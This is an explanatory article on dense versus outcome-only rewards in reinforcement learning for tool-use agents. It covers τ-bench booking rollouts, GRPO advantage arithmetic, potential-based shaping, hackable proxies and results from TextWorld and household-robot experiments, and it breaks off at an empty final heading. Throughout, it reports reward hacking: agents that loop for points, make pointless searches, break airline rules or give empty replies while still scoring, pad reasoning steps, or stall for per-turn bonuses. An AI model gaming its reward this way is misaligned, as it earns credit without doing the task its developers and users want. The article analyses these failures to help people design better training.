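# Dense and outcome-only rewards in training long-horizon tool-use agents

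## How a tool-use agent is rewarded in training

A tool-use agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a database search or a booking function, and reading the results. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. The score, called the reward, can come once at the end, for success or failure, or developers can add rewards for progress along the way. A single reward at the end is easy to define but carries little information about a long task, while added rewards carry more information but are easier to get wrong. Researchers have compared the two approaches on tasks from travel planning to coding, and neither is better on every task.

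### Booking a flight

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated airline with 300 flights, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. A language model plays the customer. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change the airline's database, and a document of airline rules to follow. Suppose a customer wants to fly to Seattle with two suitcases. One complete attempt at the task, called a rollout, might go like this:

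1. The agent asks for a user ID, and the customer gives it.
2. The agent calls `get_user_details`. The result shows a regular member with a credit card on file.
3. The agent asks about the date, cabin, passengers and bags. The customer wants one economy seat.
4. The agent calls `search_direct_flight` and receives a list of flights with seats and prices.
5. The agent sets out the booking, offers insurance for $30 and asks for a yes. The customer agrees to the flight and declines the insurance.
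6. The agent calls `book_reservation`, filling in the flight, the passenger, the payment method and the number of bags to charge for.
7. The agent confirms the booking, and the customer ends the conversation.

Each line is one turn, made up of the agent's message or tool call and the reply. A task's horizon is the number of turns it takes. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the one the correct booking would have produced. The reward is 1 if they match exactly and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires, and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which many papers call sparse. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same all-or-nothing database comparison in τ²-bench, a later benchmark in the same family, where conversations can last up to 100 turns.

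Under the airline's rules, a regular member in economy gets one free checked bag and pays $50 for each additional one. The booking tool does not check this, so the agent has to work out the number of paid bags itself. If it wrongly enters zero, the final record has one incorrect field and the rollout earns 0, the same reward as a rollout in which the agent never looked for a flight.

A final reward of 0 doesn't show which turns caused the failure. Working out how much each turn contributed to the result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the number of turns grows. According to Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), agent rollouts typically run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one coding setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

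Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to start from, so most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example rollouts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a strong model attempt 5,000 travel-planning requests, kept 1,198 successful rollouts and trained smaller models on them. The largest of these models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 0.1% of the test tasks before fine-tuning and 19.7% after it, before reinforcement learning began.

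### Four signals that papers call dense

"Dense" loosely means any signal that grades more than final success. Papers use the word for at least four different things.

Partial credit is the share of checks that the result passes, and it is given once, at the end. Suppose the program compares six fields of the reservation: flight, cabin, passenger, payment, bags and insurance. The booking with the wrong bag count then scores 5/6, about 0.83, instead of the 0 it gets from the outcome reward. Wu and colleagues call this kind of reward "dense". Their densest reward adds up several scores for the finished travel plan and gives nothing while the agent is still searching for flights and hotels. Partial credit therefore contains no more information than the outcome reward about which turn went wrong.

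A rule-based turn-level reward grades individual tool calls. A program might compare each call with a list of reference calls and give 0.1 for looking up the right customer and another 0.1 for searching the right route. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) studies such rewards. They take little compute and are consistent, but they need either reference calls or some visible sign of progress. For example, a program that watches only for changes in the database cannot grade turns 1 to 5 of the booking, because those turns don't change it.

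A judge that scores each turn, called a process reward model, can fill that gap. Some developers train one on labelled steps, and others prompt a general language model. A judge could reward the agent for offering insurance, which leaves no trace in the database when the customer declines. Its scores can also be wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of step-by-step mathematics solutions, are incorrect. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that prompted judges are biased towards wordy answers and unreliable on complicated facts.

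The densest signal is a target for every token. A teacher model takes the agent's output and computes, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the agent's probabilities towards the teacher's. This method, called distillation, strictly speaking involves no reward, since the agent learns to match the teacher whether or not the task succeeds. The teacher may be a larger model or, in self-distillation, the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a successful solution.

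Results for one of these signals may not hold for another. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on the retail tasks of τ²-bench. The researchers collected one batch of rollouts from a 14-billion-parameter model, made a single training update from that batch under each reward, and scored the updated models on database checks in held-out tasks. The starting model scored 0.522. Training on the outcome reward lowered the score to 0.484, while partial credit spread evenly over all turns raised it to 0.563. When the same credit was concentrated on the turns at which the database had moved towards the goal, the model scored 0.510. Concentrating it on random turns gave 0.513.

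So the same measurement of progress helped as partial credit but not as a turn-level reward. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact that progress is measurable only when something in the database changes. In 98% of rollouts, all of the measured progress fell on a single turn, the final write. Success takes five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups, and those lookups earned nothing under the turn-level reward. The comparison covers one update and at most five random seeds per reward, so it shows the initial direction of each reward's effect, not the outcome of a long training run.

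Targets for every token can also fail when they conflict with the final outcome. In *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a corrected version of the airline tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded in 43.8% of held-out attempts. Training on an outcome reward raised the rate to 58.3%, while self-distillation lowered it to 31.7%. On tasks that require a booking, a change or a cancellation, the self-distilled model's success rate fell to zero. It had drifted towards answering without tools, which still worked for customers who only wanted information. Ding and colleagues suspect that the teacher favoured such answers but do not claim to have proved it. *ToolOPD* (2026) also finds that a teacher's targets treat all tool decisions alike and can conflict with the final outcome. Its method, which suppresses the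 conflicting targets, beat both plain distillation and reinforcement learning on several tool-use benchmarks. This result suggests that the problem lies more in targets that ignore the outcome than in giving a signal at every token.

### From rewards to advantages

Many agent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematics problems. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training runs that failed, sets out the loop. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a rule that gives probabilities to actions, produces a group of rollouts for the same task. A reward function scores them. GRPO then converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the others in its group:

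A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch of rollouts. Comparing rollouts of the same task avoids penalizing the policy for a hard task, since the difficulty is the same for the whole group.

Every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. A correct flight search in a failed booking is therefore penalized as much as the wrong bag count, and the closing pleasantries in a successful booking are reinforced as much as the correct count. These errors should average out over enough rollouts, because correct searches also appear in successful bookings, but this can take very many rollouts. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a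 single-turn task.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process reward models. It normalises the step scores across the whole group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. Different turns can then have different advantages, and a poor step lowers the advantage of the tokens that led up to it.

Three groups of four rollouts illustrate the basic formula. The groups are small to keep the arithmetic short; Wu and colleagues used groups of eight, and *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. The standard deviation here is the population version, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

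| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.141 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

If one rollout succeeds and three fail, the successful rollout's reward is 0.75 above the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives +1.73. Each failed rollout's reward is 0.25 below the mean, which gives −0.58. The update makes the successful rollout more likely and the failed ones less likely.

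When all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The same happens when all four succeed. With an outcome reward, the model therefore learns only from informative groups, those with at least one success and one failure. How often they occur depends on the policy's success rate and the group size. Verma reports a run on a task too hard for the model, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. In another of Verma's runs, 70% of the steps showed no reward, but the model was still learning steadily from the remaining groups, and the team almost stopped the run before noticing.

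In the last row of the table, all four rollouts have also failed. An outcome reward would have scored them 0, 0, 0, 0, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Partial credit ranks the failures, so the policy can still learn from the group. Zhou and colleagues found that this ranking accounts for most of the benefit of partial credit in their comparison. When they reduced their finely graded reward to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), it kept 96% of its lead over the outcome reward, so measuring the differences between failed rollouts more precisely added little.

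The same row also shows a risk of using partial credit. The best rollout failed and beat the group mean by only 0.2, yet its advantage of +1.41 is close to the +1.73 of a real success. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Partial credits of 0.42, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 would also give +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A small difference in partial credit can therefore affect the policy update about as much as the difference between success and failure. This speeds up learning when the small difference reflects a better booking. But when it comes from noise in the scoring, or from a check that hardly matters to the customer, training still reinforces the higher-scoring rollout almost as strongly as a real success.

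Normalisation distorts outcome rewards too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that groups with nearly all successes or nearly all failures have a small standard deviation and so produce larger advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement in a task's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). That is 2 for a task the policy solves half the time, 3.3 at a success rate of 10% and about 10 at 1%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, weights all tasks equally. It also preserves the size of gaps in partial credit. In the table, the success would get +0.75 and the best failure only +0.2. Two experiments with identical rewards can therefore push a policy differently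 if only one normalises.

Two further settings limit how far the policy moves. GRPO clips each update, typically once a token's probability has changed by about 20% from its value when the policy produced the rollout. Many runs also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. The penalty makes it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the reward, but it also limits exploration. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, and Ding and colleagues used 0.05 for their outcome-reward run on the airline tasks. Wu and colleagues removed it so that their agents would explore more widely. These differences make it harder to compare rewards across papers.

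### The case for each side

With outcome rewards, learning starts slowly and credit is hard to assign. Dense rewards address both problems. An agent that gets each turn right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to recover, completes a 7-turn booking in 70% of attempts but a 50-turn task in only 8%. A weaker agent may have almost no successes to learn from in thousands of rollouts. *RSPO* (2026) adds that training on outcomes alone can confine the policy to a narrow range of behaviour, so it never tries some routes that would succeed. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two kinds of reward directly in mathematics, and got better results on two benchmarks by scoring each reasoning step than by scoring the final answer. This is weak evidence about agents, because solving a mathematics problem involves no customer or database.

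One argument against dense rewards is that they may not measure exactly what the designer wants, so an agent can earn reward without achieving the goal. This is called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for collecting items on the course. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. Similarly, a booking agent that earns 0.1 for each successful flight search and 1 for a completed booking could earn more from eleven searches than from the booking. Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. One form of it is mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but most of the rewards that developers give to language-model agents do not take that form. Yang and colleagues conclude that each added component gives the agent one more thing to exploit, which makes sparse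 rewards harder to hack.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still earn a reward of 1 while breaking the airline's rules, for instance by changing a reservation without waiting for the customer to confirm. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that the model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with an empty response and still scored 93.3.

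## A bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem on added rewards

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the way back. Language-model agents have since behaved similarly, collecting rewards for single steps without finishing the task.

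In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal at one end. Each ordinary move earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. A direct ride from the far end takes three ordinary moves and the final one, so it earns 97. If the designer adds 3 for every ordinary move towards the goal, a forward move earns 2, a backward move still earns −1, and the direct ride earns 106. But moving forward and back earns 1 and leaves the bicycle where it was, so an agent that does this 1,000 times before riding to the goal earns 1,106. Because another loop always adds 1, there is no highest-earning ride.

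If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward move, the loop of going forward and back has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything. The added rewards then total exactly 9 for every ride from the far end to the goal, however many detours it includes, so the direct ride is again the best.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential. A state is everything that bears on what can happen next, which for a booking agent means the conversation so far and the contents of the database. The reward added to each turn is

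F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues note that it is commonly set to 1 in language-model training, which means no discounting. According to the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards. For a rollout of three turns with γ = 1, they are

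[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This also holds with discounting, because the γΦ(s₁) from the first turn cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. If the potential at the end is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy's average total changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for language-model agents with a fixed number of turns, in which the potential may also depend on the turn number. Its experiments set all potentials to 0 and reward only the final result.

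For the airline agent, a designer could set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has the customer's record, 0.6 once it has found a suitable flight, and 0 at the end. The agent receives 0.3 for each of the two steps of progress, and the outcome reward minus 0.6 on the last turn. The total is 1 for a successful booking and 0 for a failed one, the same as under the outcome reward alone. The agent receives nothing for searching for the same flight again, because the potential is already 0.6.

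The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The potential must depend on the state alone. A bonus for an action, whatever state it leads to, does not qualify.
- The potential must be 0 at the end of every rollout, including those that the agent abandons or that reach the turn limit. If the program simply stops at the limit without subtracting the last potential, an agent that finds a flight and never books it keeps 0.6.
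- Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end. A turn limit ensures this.
- The shaping formula and the training method must use the same γ. If the formula uses 0.99 but the trainer adds up rewards without discounting, each turn spent at a potential of 0.6 costs 0.006. Over 50 turns that comes to 0.3, a penalty for slowness that nobody intended.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor one can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. The most helpful potential would be the reward that the best policy can still expect from each state. The designer usually doesn't know this reward but can use a rough estimate instead. In one test problem that Klassen describes, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a goal. The potential rises with each flag by one fifth of the estimated length of the journey.

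Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of change is safe in every environment. A different added reward may still be harmless for a particular task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes two common cases. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't be collected endlessly, but it can still change which rollouts score best. A bonus on every step is riskier because it can favour long rollouts and give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

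### Shaping under group comparison

As *TAPO* (2026) describes, methods such as GRPO start all rollouts in a group from the same state and sum each rollout's step rewards to get its reward. If those step rewards include potential-based terms, every total in the group changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The group mean changes by that amount too and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are identical to those without shaping. Four failed bookings that reached different stages still have equal totals, and the policy still learns nothing from them.

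Partial credit can help with such a group because it breaks the condition that the final potential be 0. *Tev* (2026) deliberately drops this condition. It rewards each step by the change in potential, but lets the agent keep the potential it has reached at the end, which is 1 only if the task passes its check. Failed rollouts then receive different totals, and a passing rollout always scores higher than a failing one.

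That ordering holds for single rollouts but not for averages, which are what training optimises. Suppose one policy passes half its attempts and ends its failures at a potential of 0, while a second passes only 40% but ends its failures at 0.9. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.94, so training would favour the policy that completes fewer tasks. With one advantage per rollout, an added reward cannot both rank failures and keep the guarantee.

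Shaping can make a difference when each turn receives its own advantage. If the credit for a turn is the sum of all rewards from that turn onwards, the shaping terms add up to −Φ of the state in which the turn began. This total doesn't depend on what the agent did in that state, so on average shaping favours no action over another. But it can reduce noise by giving an agent less credit for completing an almost finished booking than for rescuing one from a bad position. The terms cancel again if the method compares only turns that began in the same state. GiGPO, a method that *TAPO* describes, adds a similar comparison between turns with the same observation from the environment.

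Some methods instead credit each turn only with its own step reward. The proof doesn't cover them because it relies on adding up rewards over the whole rollout. An agent that cancels a wrong reservation before making the right one might first lower the potential and then raise it, so the cancellation looks like a mistake when judged alone. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise states formally that the best behaviour under step rewards depends on their cumulative value, not on isolated scores.

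Normalising each turn separately can also break the guarantee. The table shows four failed three-turn rollouts that all start and end at a potential of 0. For each turn, the trainer subtracts the mean of the four changes in potential and divides by their standard deviation.

| Rollout | Changes in potential | Sum | Normalised changes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2, −0.2, 0 | 0 | +1.73, −1.00, +0.58 | +1.31 |
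| B | 0, +0.6, −0.6 | 0 | −0.58, +1.67, −1.73 | −0.64 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.58, −0.33, +0.58 | −0.33 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.58, −0.33, +0.58 | −0.33 |

Rollout A gained 0.2 on a turn when the other rollouts neither gained nor lost, so the trainer divided its gain by a small standard deviation, 0.087. It lost the same 0.2 on a turn with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its gain therefore counts for more than its loss, and training again rewards going round in a loop. Omitting the division, as Dr. GRPO does for whole rollouts, would leave all four sums at 0.

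*TACO* (2026) trains tool-use agents with a reward in potential form. It gives the cancellation proof but claims no guarantee for the complete training method, because it applies GRPO's normalisation to whole rollouts and only approximates the value of each state.

### Process reward models and the guarantee

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, argues that the guarantee for potential-based shaping makes process reward models principled, but this is true only if the model's scores enter the reward as differences between states. A typical process reward model grades each step, say from 0 to 1, and training adds up the grades. Ten steps graded 0.8 total 8, and twenty total 16. Unlike differences between states, these grades don't cancel when summed, so the agent can get more reward by taking more steps.

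*Stop Summation* (2025) reports this kind of failure in mathematics. When training added up the step scores, the model wrote more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and fewer steps that worked towards a solution. Subtracting an average score for every step caused the opposite problem. Longer answers lost more, so the model shifted towards answers with few steps.

A developer can obtain the guarantee by having the model score the state before and after each turn, adding the difference to the reward, and setting the final potential to 0. The best policy then stays the same even if the judge is biased, but it may change if the judge scores the same state inconsistently. For example, if the judge gives a state 0.7 at the end of one turn and 0.5 at the start of the next, the 0.2 difference stays in the total reward. Storing each score and using it in both places avoids this.

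Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two ways of scoring steps by their effect on the outcome. One is the Q-value, the average final reward if the agent takes an action and a given policy then finishes the task. The other is the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average final reward the same policy would get from the state before the action. (GRPO's advantage is relative to a group instead of a state.) They prove that rewarding steps by their advantage preserves the best policy, whichever policy finishes the task, while rewarding them by Q-value does not always do so. An advantage equals the ordinary reward plus the average change in expected final reward, so it is potential-based shaping with expected final reward as the potential.

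For example, an agent can rebook a customer with tool A, which works 60% of the time whatever the agent does next, or with tool B, which always works if the agent then fills in a form correctly. The current policy chooses A, and whenever it does use B, it gets the form wrong.

| Route | Chance of success | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
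| Tool B, correct form | 1.0 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

The worse route scores higher with Q-values, because they count the same 60% chance twice. With advantages, tool B scores 0.4 higher, which is the real difference. Some developers label steps by letting a model continue from each one and recording how often it succeeds, which estimates a Q-value. Jia and colleagues say that using such estimates as rewards is theoretically incorrect, and construct a case in which doing so loses at least a third of the maximum reward. The result for advantages holds only if the estimates are accurate in the states that the new policy visits, and the possible loss from errors grows with the horizon.

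Scores without the potential form can still work on a particular task. *Agentic In-Context Learning* gives the exact condition: at every point in the task, each action with the highest cumulative step reward must also lead to the best outcome. The shaping theorem doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to establish it for each task.

### When a proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more generally when it is safe to train on a proxy, a reward that differs from what the designer wants. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

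Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, but not if it can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on 90% of days. It averages 0.9 in proxy reward and 1.9 in true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

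Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it changes every policy's average by the same amount. Partial credit is generally hackable, as the policies averaging 0.5 and 0.94 illustrate. Other unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but this exception offers little protection because a language model draws its actions from probabilities that training adjusts continuously.

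The definition is very strict, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice, and their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition relative to a base policy: hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict. For a tool-use agent, the natural base policy is the fine-tuned model. If training raises its success rate from 20% to 30% but also teaches it to make pointless searches to earn reward, the later definition does not count this as hacking.

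### Whether step feedback is necessary

If added rewards carry these risks, it matters how much a developer loses by doing without them. Jia and colleagues studied this for a fixed collection of recorded rollouts, each labelled only with its total reward. They assume the total is a sum of unseen step rewards and estimate these by least squares, choosing the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. A shopper could work out the price of each grocery item in the same way, using many receipts that list the items but show only the total. A developer can then train on the estimated step rewards as if someone had supplied them.

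When the estimated rewards are used to predict the average reward of a new policy, the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the horizon, n the number of rollouts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the recorded policy take the same action in the same state. Data with true step rewards also need good coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that data with only totals are statistically no worse, up to factors that grow as a power of the horizon. Those factors can be large, since n has to grow with the cube of H to keep the bound constant. Going from 7 turns to 50 multiplies n by about 364. This is an upper bound, and the real requirement may be lower.

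C compares single actions rather than whole rollouts. If a new policy is twice as likely to take a certain action at each of 50 turns, the complete sequence becomes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely, but C can still be only 2 when different routes lead to the same states.

This advantage largely disappears for language models. Their state contains all the text so far, so different routes never reach the same state, and C becomes about as large as the ratio for whole rollouts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that choose one token at a time. A developer could define a smaller state, such as the contents of the airline's database, but that leaves out what the customer has said. The theorem also requires the recorded policy to sometimes take the actions a good policy would need. It doesn't cover agents that collect new rollouts as they learn, which is how GRPO works.

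Jia and colleagues suggest that when step feedback does better in practice, the training algorithm is the likely cause, not a lack of information in the outcomes. GRPO with an outcome reward is a plausible example, since it gives every turn the same advantage.

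## Text-game and household agents: how often to reward

In a text game, a researcher can change how often an agent earns a reward without changing anything else, because the program that generates the game also produces its solution. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) does this with TextWorld, which generates adventure games. The agent types commands and reads what happens. A short game might require it to take a keycard from a case, unlock a chest with the card, open the chest and take out a calendar.

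### Reward density in TextWorld

Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 3,000 episodes under three settings of TextWorld's built-in scoring. The sparse setting rewards only winning the game, which averages one reward per 10.22 steps. The two dense settings also give rule-based, turn-level rewards for intermediate steps. They ran the comparison with both PPO and RLOO as the training algorithm and tested each agent on 100 new games. The untrained model won 29% of these games.

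| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (winning only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that dense rewards significantly improve performance and that the best density depends on the algorithm. For PPO, they cite the rise from 41% to 58%. That comparison omits the density in the middle row, where PPO did worse than with the sparse reward and no better than the untrained model. Anyone who tested only that density would have concluded that dense rewards keep PPO from improving.

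The two algorithms use rewards differently. PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. The advantage of an action depends on how the prediction changes:

δ = reward + γ × (prediction after) − (prediction before)

Suppose the critic's value estimate is 0.4 before the agent unlocks the chest and 0.6 afterwards. With γ = 1, unlocking the chest has a δ of +0.2 even if the game doesn't reward it. PPO adds up the δ values from that point on, usually giving later ones less weight. An accurate critic therefore provides step-by-step credit even when the only reward comes at the end, but an inaccurate one credits the wrong steps.

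RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, has no critic. It compares each rollout with the other rollouts of the same task:

A = reward − average reward of the others

For four rollouts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO's advantages are +1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33. Apart from a constant factor, these are GRPO's advantages before division by the standard deviation. In this standard form of RLOO, as in GRPO, the timing of the rewards makes no difference, but dense rewards can still rank failed games. That would explain why RLOO gained 20 points from the middle density and nothing more from the highest, since Zhou and colleagues also gained little from scoring partial credit more finely.

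Wang and Ammanabrolu don't explain PPO's failure at the middle density. They warn that badly designed intermediate rewards can add noise, but the densest setting used the same built-in scoring and worked best. The critic may have had trouble predicting rewards that arrived at some steps and not at others. Chance could also explain part of the 12-point drop. With 100 test games, each success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the paper gives one figure per setting without showing how much results vary between training runs.

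Other settings mattered as much as reward density. In tuning runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and PPO, increasing the KL penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.01 raised the success rate from 0.43 to 0.78, while lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 reduced it from 0.78 to 0.66. This small change in γ has a large effect because this version of PPO applies the discount at every token, so a reward 100 tokens away shrinks to 37% of its value. The paper gives the 0.01 penalty as the basis for all its experiments, but its appendix lists 0.001 as the default for PPO. So it is unclear which value the density comparison used, and whether the middle density would have failed with the other.

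The same paper reports a much larger benefit from a denser reward in programming. Wang and Ammanabrolu used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with tests. The model scored 4% before this training. A reward for passing every test raised the score to 4.2%, and partial credit for the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. Rewards based on tests written by other models raised it to only 7.2% and 9.3%.

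The paper calls these figures success rates but says that for SWE-Gym it reports the share of tests passed. If so, the partial-credit agent trained on the same measure used to evaluate it. An agent can pass more tests without solving more problems, so the rise to 22% doesn't show how many more problems it solved.

### Subgoals for household robots

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, tested two kinds of added reward separately and together. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads camera images as well as text, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO. One set of tasks takes place in a simulated household. The agent chooses actions such as "find an apple" or "open the refrigerator" and has up to 30 turns. In the other set, it controls a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, sort shapes or wipe a table, with up to 15 turns. The reward for each turn is the sum of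 three parts:

| Part | Household tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | +4 for completing the task | +3 for completing the task |
| Subgoals, first time only | +1 for each condition met, such as a washed apple | +1 for bringing the gripper near an object the task involves |
| Behaviour, every turn | −0.5 for an action that is impossible, such as picking something up with full hands | +0.5 for describing more than 75% of the objects correctly, −0.5 for less than 25% |

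Chen and colleagues tested the agents on about 100 tasks of each kind, from categories that the agents had not seen in training.

| Training | Household success (%) | Robot-arm success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47 | 32.3 |
| Outcome reward | 46 | 41.7 |
| Outcome and subgoals | 49 | 42.8 |
| Outcome and behaviour | 47 | 41.7 |
| All three | 60 | 43.8 |

In the household, reinforcement learning with only the outcome reward did not improve the agent's score, which was 47% before training and 46% after. Adding the other two rewards raised it to 60%. For the robot arm, most of the improvement came from the outcome reward, and adding the other two raised success by 2.1 points, or about two more tasks.

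Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to horizon. The shortest arm tasks take only four or five steps, so the critic can assign credit from the final result. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The household agent received 15 rounds of PPO training and the arm agent 50, so the outcome reward might also have worked for the household agent with more training. The added rewards were different too, and only the arm agent's training continued to update the part of the model that processes images.

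The household results also suggest that the two added rewards work much better together than separately. The subgoal reward alone gained 3 points and the behaviour reward alone gained 1, while the combination gained 14. Chen and colleagues attribute this to guiding the agent towards progress while discouraging bad actions. But with 100 tasks, gains of 1 or 3 points are too small to distinguish from chance, and even the 14-point gain is only about twice its standard error. An independent repetition would be needed to show that the rewards depend on each other this much.

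The reward values for the robot arm may encourage stalling. Chen and colleagues write that the success reward should exceed anything the agent can accumulate from the other parts. Yet an agent that describes its surroundings correctly for all 15 turns collects 7.5 in behaviour rewards. If it completes the task on turn 5, the episode ends and it collects only 5.5, made up of 2.5 for descriptions and 3 for success. Stalling would therefore earn more, even after the discount of 0.99 per turn. They don't report that the agent learned to stall, and its success rate rose slightly, so the flaw may not have mattered over 50 rounds. The household subgoals avoid the problem because the agent can earn the reward for each one only once.

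The way PPO assigned credit affected success nearly as much as the rewards did. Chen and colleagues' critic makes one prediction per turn and gives all tokens in the turn the same advantage. With the same rewards, when they replaced it with a critic that makes a prediction at every token, household success fell from 60% to 48% and arm success from 43.8% to 35.4%. Wang and Ammanabrolu's PPO also uses a token-level critic, which might partly explain its erratic response to reward density.

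### Step credit from repeated states

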